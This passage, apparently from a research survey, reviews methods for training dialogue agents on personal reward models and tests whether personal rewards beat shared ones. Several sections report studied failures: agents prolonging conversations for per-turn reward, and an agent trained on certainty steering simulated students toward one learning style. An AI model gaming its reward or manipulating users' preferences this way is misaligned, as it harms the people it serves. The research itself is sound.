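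A digital twin's accuracy needs to be compared with that of a twin given no information about the person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports such a comparison by Peng and colleagues, who tested twins on survey questions across 164 outcomes. Twins with a full persona reached an accuracy of 0.748, twins with 14 demographic facts 0.746, and twins with an empty persona 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so most of the accuracy above chance required no information about the person. Survey answers aren't choices between replies, but a judge can also get most of its accuracy without personal information. Ryan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 68.1% of Arena choices with no personal information and 66.4% with SynthesizeMe's. They suggest that Gemini's developers may have trained it on the public Arena data, in which case it had already learned what Arena users tend to like.

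## Training a dialogue agent on a personal reward

Developers can use a reward model for one person to train an agent or to choose among its replies. The methods differ in cost, in how much data each person must supply and in how far they can change the agent's behaviour.

### Separate agents, a shared agent or an unchanged model

The most direct way to train an agent on a personal reward is to train a separate policy for each person. This can change any of the agent's behavior, including when it asks questions and how it handles a long conversation. Storage is a minor obstacle. With the low-rank corrections described earlier, a model with 128 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 8.4 million extra weights per person, or 17 megabytes. Training is a much larger obstacle, because the agent has to write many replies for the reward model to score. With 1,000 prompts and 64 replies to each, the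 agent writes 64,000 replies for one person, and training has to start again when that person's reward model changes.

Developers can instead train one conditioned policy, π(y | x, p_u), which takes a description or vector of the person, p_u, as an extra input. This requires data from many people but only one training run, and a new person needs to supply only enough history for a description. The agent may learn to ignore the description, as VPL's reward model can ignore its hidden vector. It may also misread a description unlike any in its training data.

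The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and apply the personal reward while it answers. Best-of-N sampling generates N replies and sends the one with the highest reward, but it can't make any reply more than N times as likely. If the model writes the kind of reply a person wants once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 contains one 6% of the time. Reward-guided decoding, as in CoPe and Drift, steers the choice of each word, so it can produce replies that sampling rarely would. But it must score unfinished replies and do extra computation at every step. Both methods can use an updated reward immediately. However, a reward model that predicts choices more accurately does not always steer an agent to better replies.

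*Personalizing a Dialogue System with Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that took coffee orders and had separate general and personal rewards. The agent chose each reply by estimating future reward as the sum of a general part and a personal part. The general part had about 85,000 weights, which the agent learned mainly from 52 regular customers. The personal part had fewer than 100 weights per customer and recorded how likely they were to choose each drink, size, temperature and address. The agent earned a general reward of 1.0 when the customer paid and a personal reward of 0.3 when they accepted its suggestion, and it lost 0.2 when they declined.

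Mo and colleagues tested the personalised agent on 20 other customers, with about 11 training dialogues each. It was better than a model trained only on the 52 regular customers at picking the real next reply from among random ones. In one example, that model's top choice was to deliver to the wrong address, while the personalised agent offered the customer's usual order. Fewer than 100 weights are enough when a person's taste is a choice from a short menu, but preferences in open conversation aren't limited to a short list of options.

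### Learning from users' complaints

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), a method developed at Meta that trains a conditioned policy on real conversations. The conversations come from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

GPT-4o first sorted the users' messages. It classified 27.1% as opening a conversation, 40.4% as making a new request, 26.5% as trying again with feedback, 4.8% as trying again without feedback and 1.3% as expressing satisfaction. After the fifth turn, messages with feedback made up 83% of the total. However, the feedback category includes follow-up questions that aren't complaints. In one example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in an imagined world and then asks how its social classes see the practice. The 26.5% figure therefore probably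 overstates how often users are dissatisfied.

A language model then writes a persona summary for each user, with up to five points about how they want the assistant to respond. In a sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious tone and only 4.9% a casual one, while 77.1% preferred structured replies and 9.1% free-form ones. A shared reward could satisfy most users on both tone and structure. Users were more divided about length, with 49.9% wanting expansive replies and 36.0% concise ones.

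RLHI creates training pairs in two ways. In one, the agent revises its earlier reply to follow the user's feedback, and the revision becomes the preferred reply and the original the rejected one. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B. The agent therefore revises a Llama reply using feedback that the user gave on ChatGPT's reply.

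Many requests come with no feedback. For each of these, the agent writes 64 replies with the persona in its prompt, and a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scores them with the same persona in its input. The highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Athene is a general reward model, so its scores are personal only as far as the persona text affects them.

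Both kinds of pair feed the same objective, which is direct preference optimisation with the persona added:

maximise the average of log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺ | x, p_u) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p_u)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p_u) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p_u)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap into a probability. Before training, π equals π_ref, so the difference in brackets is zero and σ gives 50%. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10. The difference is then 20, multiplying by β gives 2, and σ(2) is about 88%. In a reply of 200 tokens, a change of 10 averages only 0.05 per token.

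Because the formula includes the persona, the same reply can be the preferred one for Ana and the rejected one for Ben. But an agent can also do well on this objective by learning to write replies that nearly everyone prefers.

Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations from each of 100 users for evaluation. OpenAI's o3 compared each of the agent's replies with ChatGPT's original, first on how well it fitted the user's persona and then overall. The most informative comparison is with an agent trained on the same prompts in the same way, but with rewards that ignore the persona. They also compared the agent trained on revised replies with one trained on replies rewritten without the user's feedback. They tested every agent both with and without a persona in its prompt.

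| Win rate against ChatGPT | Persona fit, no persona in prompt | Persona fit, persona in prompt | Overall, no persona in prompt | Overall, persona in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 38.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 52.7% | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewards that use the persona | 61.0% | 62.3% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
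| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 54.6% | 62.5% | 52.0% | 54.9% |

Without a persona in the prompt, training on persona-based rewards raised the overall score by 18.8 points, while training on rewards that ignore the persona raised it by 15.4. The 3.4-point difference is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of at least 2.4 points. That margin assumes about 1,700 test replies, an estimate based on the paper's breakdown of first and later turns.

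The agent's lead on persona fit is 8.3 points when it sees only the current conversation and 8.1 when it also has a persona. The lead is too large to be noise, but it hardly depends on the persona. The agent may have become better at noticing cues within a conversation. It may also have learned preferences that most personas share, such as a serious tone and clear structure.

Training on persona-based rewards seems to have changed some of the agent's behavior toward all users. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark without user histories, this agent won 83.4% of comparisons, against 73.3% for the agent whose rewards ignored the persona. After correction for length, the scores were 77.9% and 77.0%, so the first agent seems to write longer replies even for people it knows nothing about.

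There is better evidence that the agent trained on users' feedback uses personas. Adding a persona to its prompt raised persona fit by 7.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the agent trained on rewrites without feedback. Giving the feedback-trained agent another user's persona would have tested this more directly, but Jin and colleagues don't report doing this.

In the human study, ten recruits each judged 50 replies. They preferred the two RLHI agents to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The recruits were not the WildChat users whose conversations they read, and they did not judge the agent trained on rewards that ignore the persona. Since o3 also rated that agent far above the original model, the human results don't show how much of the improvement comes from personalization. A separate experiment confirms that feedback can improve an agent for everyone. Simulated users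 pointed out faulty steps in mathematics solutions, and training on this feedback without personas raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### Rewards over a whole conversation

RLHI uses earlier turns as context but scores one reply at a time. This can discourage useful questions, because a question may score badly even if it improves later replies. Suppose an agent that answers immediately scores 0.5 on each of four turns, for a total of 2.0. An agent that first asks what the person wants might score 0 on the first turn and 0.9 on each of the next three, for a total of 2.7. Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains the agent on the total, usually with later rewards discounted.

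In many set-ups, the agent gets a reward only at the end of the conversation, which gives it little help in learning which turn earned the reward. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward after every turn for learning about the user. The user's type is hidden, so the method keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible type. In theory, the agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's old probability by the chance that such a user would give the latest reply, then rescaling the results so they sum to 1. In practice, a separate language model reads the conversation and estimates the probabilities.

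For example, suppose a student prefers to learn through either stories or hands-on activities, and the belief starts at 0.5 for each. The teacher asks how the student likes to learn, and the student mentions stories. Suppose 90% of students who prefer stories would say this, compared with 10% of the others. The belief that the student prefers stories then rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the student does prefer stories, the teacher's reward for this turn is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Another version uses the increase in the logarithm of the belief, ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. Wan and colleagues multiplied these rewards by 9 before adding them to the main reward. A turn that leaves the belief at 0.5 gets no curiosity reward.

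Wan and colleagues rely on a theorem that rewards of this kind can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. But the theorem holds only if the curiosity rewards cancel out over time, as they do in an endless conversation with discounting. In a conversation that stops after ten turns, they add up to the final belief in the user's true type minus the initial belief. Unless the designers correct for this at the last turn, the agent is also rewarded for making the user's type clear by the end, and the factor of 9 makes that reward important.

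Wan and colleagues tested the method with simulated students and had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare the conversations. Gemini judged that the agent with the curiosity reward adapted better than one trained without it in 75% of comparisons. This rose to 94% for students who preferred stories but fell to 56.5% for those who preferred hands-on activities. Most of the gain therefore came from the students who preferred stories, which fits the concern that ordinary training settles on one style for everybody. When Gemini judged the general quality of the conversations, the agent with the curiosity reward won only 40% of comparisons. The logarithmic version won most comparisons on both measures, with 74% on adaptation and 57.5% on quality.

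Telling two learning styles apart is much easier than identifying a real person's preferences. Wan and colleagues also designed a harder task, in which an adviser recommends one of eight exercise plans to a user with 20 attributes. However, the only success rate they report for it is 88%, for a scripted agent.

### Inferring a profile and using it

Knowing what someone wants does not guarantee a suitable reply. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, therefore reward both at every turn, in a method called RLPA. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a written profile and reveals it gradually. The agent replies and also lists the attributes it has inferred so far, and the profile reward compares this list with the true one:

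profile reward = 2 × (number of correct attributes) / (number listed + number in the true profile)

If the true profile has six attributes and the agent lists four, three of which are correct, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. Extra random guesses lower the score unless enough of them are right.

GPT-4o-mini also provides the second reward, for how well the reply fits the profile. It checks whether the reply is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and a single failure reduces this reward to zero. It judges the fit against the profile that the agent inferred, not the user's true one. With this reward alone, an agent could infer a profile that is easy to satisfy and then write replies that fit it, but the profile reward penalizes such guesses.

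Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and tested it on ALOE, a benchmark of conversations with simulated users. When trained with both the reply reward and the profile reward, the model scored 73.4 out of 100 for how well its replies matched the user. It scored 66.2 with only the reply reward and 45.5 with only the profile reward. Training by imitating good replies gave 44.3. When the profiles had unfamiliar kinds of attributes, the full method scored 52.7, close to GPT-4o's 54.7. No baseline was trained with the same reinforcement learning on a reward that ignored the profile, so the lead over imitation may partly reflect better training in general.

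General quality is much less of a concern with the design of *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which uses long chat histories for 1,000 simulated people. These people mostly reveal their preferences indirectly, for instance in an email they want the chatbot to polish. Each multiple-choice question offers four reasonable replies, only one of which suits the user. Jiang and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the history, so an agent that merely writes well should score about 25%.

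They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each question eight times, and each answer's training signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a signal of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so right answers become more likely.

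| Accuracy | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained model, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Trained model, short memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The version with a short memory reads the history in pieces and rewrites a summary of at most 2,048 tokens after each piece. It does this without access to the question it will have to answer. Only the final answer is rewarded, so training favours notes about the person that turn out to be useful.

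These results are stronger evidence than RLHI's results that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use someone's history. But GPT-5 generated the histories for both training and testing, so the model may have partly learned how GPT-5 hides preferences in a text. Copies of GPT-5-Chat also scored the open answers in both training and testing. Even in this favourable setting, the best model chose an unsuitable reply for nearly half the multiple-choice questions.

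### Longer conversations and repeated questions

Rewarding an agent at every turn can lead it to prolong the conversation, whether or not that helps the person. In one variant of their experiment, Wan and colleagues rewarded the accuracy of the belief about the student's style at each turn, instead of its improvement. Once the belief in the true style has reached 0.9, the reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per turn, so ten turns total 4.0 and four turns total 1.6, even if the agent learns nothing more. The agent did learn to prolong conversations. Rewarding only the gain removes most of this incentive, because the total depends on the belief at the start and end of the conversation rather than on its length. Gemini preferred the agent rewarded for logarithmic gains over the one rewarded for accuracy in 81% of comparisons of general quality.

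Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, reward an agent for keeping a simulated user talking. The simulated user is a model trained on players' conversations with characters in an online game. It imitates a particular player, based on two of that player's earlier conversations. Before each response, it estimates the probability that the player will leave. The agent's reward is 1 minus twice that probability, with a minimum of zero, so a 20% chance of leaving gives a reward of 0.6. The agent also gets credit for the rewards on possible later turns.

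Peng and colleagues recognise that this invites pointless repeated questions and attempts to stop the user leaving. Their main safeguard is to multiply the user model's probability of leaving by a factor that grows from 1 to 1.2 during training. This makes the agent's task harder but doesn't change what it is rewarded for. They also measure how varied the agent's words are, which would reveal questions repeated word for word but not reworded ones.

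The training lengthened conversations with simulated players from 3.9 exchanges to 5.2. Five human experts, who had 20 conversations with each model, also talked longer with the trained agent, averaging 4.95 exchanges compared with 4.53 before reinforcement learning. They rated it slightly higher for consistency and diversity, but no higher for engagement (2.77 out of 4, compared with 2.79). Longer conversations are therefore weak evidence that people enjoyed them more.

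Designers can also penalise repetition directly. Mo and colleagues' coffee agent received a penalty of 0.05 for every turn and 0.2 for illogical replies such as repeated questions. Its personal reward estimate counted only the choices the customer had not yet made. This is easy when an order has four parts, but harder when a question can be useful in many ways.

A reward for gains in belief only partly discourages repetition. In one of Wan and colleagues' sample conversations, a student says they learn better through stories or games, and the teacher then asks how they usually like to learn. A second answer can still make the belief more certain. If the belief rises from 0.90 to 0.97, the logarithmic reward is 0.07, or 0.67 after multiplying by 9. A penalty for each question would prevent such repetition if it exceeded these small gains, but too large a penalty would also stop the agent from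 asking useful questions.

### Errors in a reward fitted to few choices

An agent can also exploit errors in the reward itself. Suppose the true rewards of a model's replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error to each score, also drawn from a bell curve. The table shows the average result when a system picks the highest-scoring of 64 replies.

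| Standard deviation of the error | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

As the errors grow, the estimated gain rises while the true gain falls, because the system more often picks replies whose scores are too high by chance. A reward fitted to one person's ten choices is likely to have large errors. The bell-curve calculation is also optimistic because it assumes errors are no larger for unusual replies than for ordinary ones. Ana's reward model in the first section, for example, gave its highest scores to replies far longer than any she had compared. With an error like that, stronger optimisation can make the replies worse than those of an untrained agent.

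RLHI, RLPA and PersonaMem-v2 use descriptions of people rather than rewards fitted to a few choices, so their results don't measure this problem directly. They do show that unreliable rewards and data can undo much of the benefit of training. Jin and colleagues filtered out rewrites that the reward model scored below the original reply. They also removed pairs with a reward gap above 1, because large gaps often came from unclear prompts. Training on feedback raised their user-based score by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 points without it. But the filter uses the same reward model that scores replies in training, so it can't detect that model's consistent errors.

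Jiang and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a model only on open answers, which language models scored. Even on open answers, it did 3.7% worse than a model trained on a mixture with 80% multiple-choice questions. They suspect that the language models' scores were less stable than a fixed correct answer. For a real person, the nearest equivalent to a fixed answer is a choice the person has actually made, and such choices are scarce.

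Another remedy is to shrink a person's estimated differences from the shared reward, and to shrink them more when the estimates are noisier. If the true differences vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, the best estimate halves each measured difference. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true differences, it keeps only a fifth. Meta Reward Modeling does something similar when it moves a new person's weights only a short way from a common starting point. A stronger penalty for drifting from the agent's starting model also limits the harm from these errors, but it weakens the effect of the correct parts of the personal reward too.

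Developers could also refit the reward after asking the person to compare replies from the newly trained agent. These comparisons would cover the replies that the agent has learned to favour, where errors in the reward now matter most, but they would take more of the person's time.

### Rewards that the agent can influence

When an agent is trained over a whole conversation, its reward depends on the user's later responses, which the agent can influence. Suppose the agent is teaching a student who prefers stories and would rate a story lesson 6 out of 10 and a hands-on lesson 3. If the agent persuades the student that hands-on work is better, the student might rate the hands-on lesson 9. An agent trained on the final rating would then get a higher reward for changing the student's preference than for teaching the story lesson.

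Wan and colleagues saw something close to this when they rewarded certainty instead of accuracy. This version rewards a fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out the belief is. Moving from 0.5 for each style to 0.9 for stories lowers entropy by 0.37, and so does moving to 0.9 for hands-on activities, even if the student prefers stories. The accuracy reward for that second move would be −0.4.

The agent trained on certainty pushed students towards hands-on activities. Gemini judged that it adapted better than the agent without a curiosity reward in 96% of comparisons for students who preferred these activities, but in 0.5% for students who preferred stories. In one conversation, a student says they love stories and games, and the agent responds that it prefers hands-on learning too. The student then agrees and says they learn best when they can do things. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling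 behavior" and think the agent was trying to make the student look like one particular type.

The problem did not show up in Gemini's general quality ratings. When Gemini wasn't told what the student preferred, it still chose the controlling agent's conversations 65% of the time over those of the agent without a curiosity reward. However, the student was a small language model that may agree with whatever its teacher proposes. The experiment shows that an agent can learn this strategy through training, but not that real people's preferences would change as easily.

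Wan and colleagues' remedy is to reward only correct beliefs, which requires knowing the user's true type. RLPA's profile reward has the same requirement. Both rewards work in training with simulated users, whose preferences the experimenters have written down. Developers who want an agent to keep learning from real people can calculate the certainty reward without knowing the user's true type, but they can't calculate the safer accuracy reward.

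They could instead record a person's preferences before the conversation and score the agent against those. In the example, persuading the student would then earn 3 rather than 9, so the agent would do better to give the story lesson. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and an agent tied to their old preferences would serve them badly. Zhao and colleagues tested whether RLPA could adapt by changing a simulated user's profile at the sixth turn. RLPA scored 70.3 at that turn and 82.4 by the ninth, while an agent trained with direct preference optimisation dropped from 71.6 to 25.7.

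In that test, the experimenters caused the change, but in a real conversation a new preference may come from the person's own reflection or from pressure by the agent, and the transcript may look the same either way. Asking the person for a rating afterwards doesn't show which happened, since they may rate an agent highly because it persuaded them or flattered their identity. Developers could randomly assign people to this agent or to one that isn't rewarded for changing them, and compare how their preferences shift over the following weeks. This would show whether the agent changes people on average, though not whether it changed a particular person.

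## Whether a personal reward model predicts its owner better than a shared one

Training an agent on someone's personal reward is worthwhile only if that reward captures something a shared reward misses. If it does, it should predict the person's held-out choices better. In one of the strictest tests on real people's choices so far, the personal part of the reward made no measurable difference.

### Two collections of real choices

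Much of the evidence comes from two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants answered a survey and then had about six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which offered two replies at a time. These later replies were more alike than the opening ones, and their scores were closer together.

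In the survey, people mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful replies matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a model should match their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). This suggests that tastes differ, but the survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for their ratings. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that each person's slider scores contain some noise. They told the models to keep replies to 50 words, so PRISM can show little about who likes long replies.

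In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point to a further limit. People cannot show which values they prefer if all the replies on offer express similar values. They sampled four replies to the same prompt independently from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a reply with traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values".

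The researchers also tested the effect on training. A language model relabelled replies to PRISM's opening prompts as one person who consistently held a particular value would, and they fine-tuned models on those labels. The trained models beat the untrained ones in only about half of comparisons when the training used PRISM's original replies, but in about 70% to 90% when it used deliberately varied replies.

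The second dataset, Community Alignment, uses such varied replies. Its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each chose the best of four replies. On the opening turn, a model wrote three of the four to differ from one another. (The paper's often-quoted figure of 15,000 people refers to a separate survey.)

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
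| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | at least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same replies. If two participants made different choices, the reason may be their tastes or the replies they saw.

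### A reward with a removable personal part

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, start from LoRe's weighted sum of base functions. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits each person's weights into a shared term w̄ and a personal deviation δ_u:

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k (w̄_k + δ_uk) · φ_k(x, y)

In the earlier example, Clara's weights on brevity and warmth were (0.8, 0.2) and David's were (0.2, 0.8). The shared term would be (0.5, 0.5), Clara's deviation (0.3, −0.3) and David's (−0.3, 0.3). With both deviations set to zero, reply A and reply B each score 0.6 for both people, so the model can no longer predict which reply either person prefers. If accuracy on real choices stays the same when the deviations are set to zero, the deviations did not help predict those choices.

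Each base function is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that Skywork, an existing reward model, computes for a reply. Training adjusts the base functions, the shared term and the deviations together to minimise

−(average log-probability of the choices) + λ_pop · ‖shared reward‖² + λ_δ · (average of ‖personal deviation‖²)

Each part of the reward is a vector of 4,096 weights, and ‖·‖ is the length of that vector. A larger λ_δ pulls each person's reward closer to the shared one. Unlike LoRe, RBD allows negative weights.

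### No measurable gain on either dataset

Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset who each had at least 50 usable pairs in English. The median person had 225 pairs, or about 75 choices if each choice among four replies yields three pairs. Limiting the data to English may have removed some of the cultural disagreement the dataset was designed to capture.

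Skywork alone predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and RBD predicted 67.0%. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points (standard deviation 0.19 across runs), or about six of the roughly 9,000 test pairs. The shared term therefore accounts for essentially all of the three-point improvement.

On PRISM, the shared term scored 63.3% and Skywork 59.0%. As on Community Alignment, a person's own reward predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other person's. The PRISM result is weaker evidence because the median person had only 15 test pairs and the paper's further checks on the deviations used Community Alignment.

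To check adaptation to new people, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the base functions and shared term to 140 people, then fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from each new person | Shared term only | With fitted deviation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

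The deviations never helped, and with 5 or 10 pairs they seem to have fitted noise. A stronger penalty would have reduced the harm, but it could have produced a gain only if the pairs contained a usable personal signal.

The penalty in the main experiment is unlikely to have been so strong that it erased real differences between people on Community Alignment. That experiment used a λ_δ of 10, the largest value in the tuning grid, although validation accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between settings. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the test with nine values of λ_δ from 0 to 16. The deviations made no difference beyond noise at any value, including 0, which removes the penalty. They also made no difference for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

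An average could still hide a few people with very unusual tastes. Suppose 2% of people had exactly the opposite reward to everyone else. The shared reward would predict about 33% of their choices and their own reward about 67%, so using their own reward would raise the overall average by about 0.7 points. That is ten times the change in the experiment, so either fewer than 2% of people are like this or RBD failed to detect them. Milder differences would be much harder to detect.

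The researchers also split 941 people into two halves and fitted a reward to each. The first half's reward predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, almost as many as the second half's own reward, which predicted 67.2%. However, the reward fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below Skywork's 63.6% on the same pairs. The "shared" reward is shared within one dataset, which has its own people, prompts and replies.

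It is hard to say what this shared reward favours. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for eleven named qualities, which they computed from example replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven matched it better than random directions would, and confidence, helpfulness and fluency matched it most closely. But the similarities were only 0.03 to 0.08 in size, where 1 is a perfect match. The directions also depended on which language model wrote the examples. For six qualities, the directions from two models had an average similarity of 0.67, and for repetition the similarity was −0.25, which means the two directions were partly opposed.

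Reply length in words predicted only 50.8% of choices. This could mean that few people care about length, or that preferences for long and short replies cancel out across people. Fitting a length preference to each person and testing it on their held-out choices would distinguish the two.

### Positive controls with planted rewards

A null result can mean that people hardly differ or that the method cannot detect their differences. Researchers can check the second possibility with a positive control, a test in which they have deliberately included the effect.

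Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated people, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. For each of 60 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 replies, one high and one low in each quality. All the simulated people judged the same 1,200 replies. If each person had judged replies written for them, a shared reward could have scored well just by detecting which replies were tailored. Each simulated person always chose the reply that scored higher on their planted reward. The researchers dropped pairs on which a person was nearly indifferent, and tested the rewards on prompts not used in training.

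| Reward used to predict a person's choices | Accuracy on one split |
|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.48 |
| Shared reward | 0.52 |
| Another person's fitted reward | about 0.58 |
| The person's own fitted reward | 0.91 |
| The person's true, planted reward | 1.00 |

The own-versus-other gap averaged 40 points over four splits, compared with about zero on the real datasets. RBD can therefore find personal rewards when people differ strongly and choose consistently.

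The 60 simulated people may be less varied than their number suggests. RBD predicted 89% of their choices with only one base function. A model with one base function can rank the replies in only two ways, one the reverse of the other, so most of the people must fall into two groups with opposite preferences. LoRe cannot use negative weights, so it scored 51% with one base function, but it reached 89% with two.

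Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether each person's fitted reward was closer to their own planted reward than to anyone else's. RBD matched only about half of people to their own reward, though this was 16 percentage points more than LoRe on average. A fitted reward can therefore predict 91% of someone's choices and still be closer to the planted reward of another person with similar tastes.

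The second control used real data, the embeddings of PRISM's reply pairs (Skywork's 4,096 numbers for each reply). The researchers removed any existing preference along one direction, then planted a preference along the same direction, with opposite signs for two groups of people. The planted preference was half the size of a typical difference between a chosen and a rejected reply. With 15 pairs per person, a reward fitted to the individual predicted 88% of choices, and a single shared reward predicted 57%. Without the planted preference, the figures were 54% and 57%. Fifteen pairs are therefore enough to detect a preference of that size.

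Real tastes may be much weaker. Suppose a person picks the friendlier of two replies 60% of the time. The majority of fifteen choices will then favor the friendlier reply with probability 0.79, and predicting new choices from that majority will be, on average, 5.7 percentage points more accurate than guessing. If the person picks the friendlier reply only 55% of the time, the probability falls to 0.65 and the gain to 1.5 points. If friendliness also matters in only a fifth of the pairs, the gain across all pairs is 0.3 points. The PRISM control used only two preference strengths, half and four times the size of a typical difference, so it does not show how weak a taste RBD could detect.

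The two controls also can't show what happens when someone cares about a quality that Skywork's numbers barely record, because the planted reward in each was a weighted sum of those numbers. There is some evidence that this matters. The directions for the eleven named qualities overlapped so much that they amounted to only about 3.5 independent ones, and those for safety and values were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.98. With a reward built on these numbers, it would be hard to tell someone who cares about safety from someone who cares about values. Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from this representation and these data.

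### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

LoRe did worse than RBD on Community Alignment. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only about 61% of the held-out ones, three points below Skywork without further training. Eldagla and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They tuned RBD's penalties and learning rate over 33 runs but used LoRe's released implementation, so tuning may explain some of the gap between the two methods. Wang, Zhao and colleagues saw a related pattern in reward models that read a person's past comparisons in the prompt. On one simulated dataset, including those comparisons raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%, even though reversing their labels seldom changed these models' predictions.

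*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results, with superior generalisation to new people on several datasets. Eldagla and colleagues examined the released code and found that it stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list. Only the rejected reply therefore reached the language model with square brackets and quotation marks around it. A reward model could pick the right reply in almost every pair by avoiding brackets, without learning anything about the person.

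The held-out pairs had the same formatting fault as the training pairs, so testing on them did not expose it. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59. These figures are probably for PRISM, because the corrected score matches Skywork's there. The fault had also made all of LoRe's base functions converge on the formatting signal, so the personal weights had no distinct functions to combine.

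A shared reward trained on the same files can detect brackets just as well as LoRe, so comparing the two would probably have revealed the fault. Comparing LoRe with an untrained reward model would have made personalisation seem enormously beneficial.

The released code also had an error in LoRe's optional penalty, which keeps the base functions close to the original reward model's scoring direction. The code took that direction from the wrong layer. Eldagla and colleagues corrected this too, but they switched the penalty off for their main comparison.

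They report that LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the preprocessing fault had affected the published accuracies. Readers cannot check that correspondence, so the code and the drop in accuracy after the correction are stronger evidence. The fault does not seem to have affected the later comparisons described above, since LoRe's accuracy on PRISM was about 60% in Lee and colleagues' tests and 63% in those of Cai and colleagues, far below 98%.

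### Reported gains on PRISM

Several other papers do report that personal methods beat a shared reward on PRISM. The papers used different pairs and starting models, so the scores below can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Shared reward | Personal method | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRF, new people | 60.2% | 61.6% | +1.4 |
| MRM, same inputs as the shared reward | 64.2% | 64.9% | +0.7 |
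| P-GenRM, one evaluation chain | 63.3% | 65.3% | +2.0 |
| SynthesizeMe personas in a trained reward model, 8B | 64.3% | 62.7% | −1.6 |
| P-Check | not tested | 65.1% | unknown |

VRF's 1.4-point gain is probably not due to chance. It is an average over five runs and is about three times its standard error, although that ratio is too high if the runs share test data. Lee and colleagues tuned both models, and for VRF they tried up to 240 combinations of learning rate, dropout, weight decay, number of base functions and two temperatures. A shared reward has fewer settings to tune, but an unequal search could still account for part of the gain.

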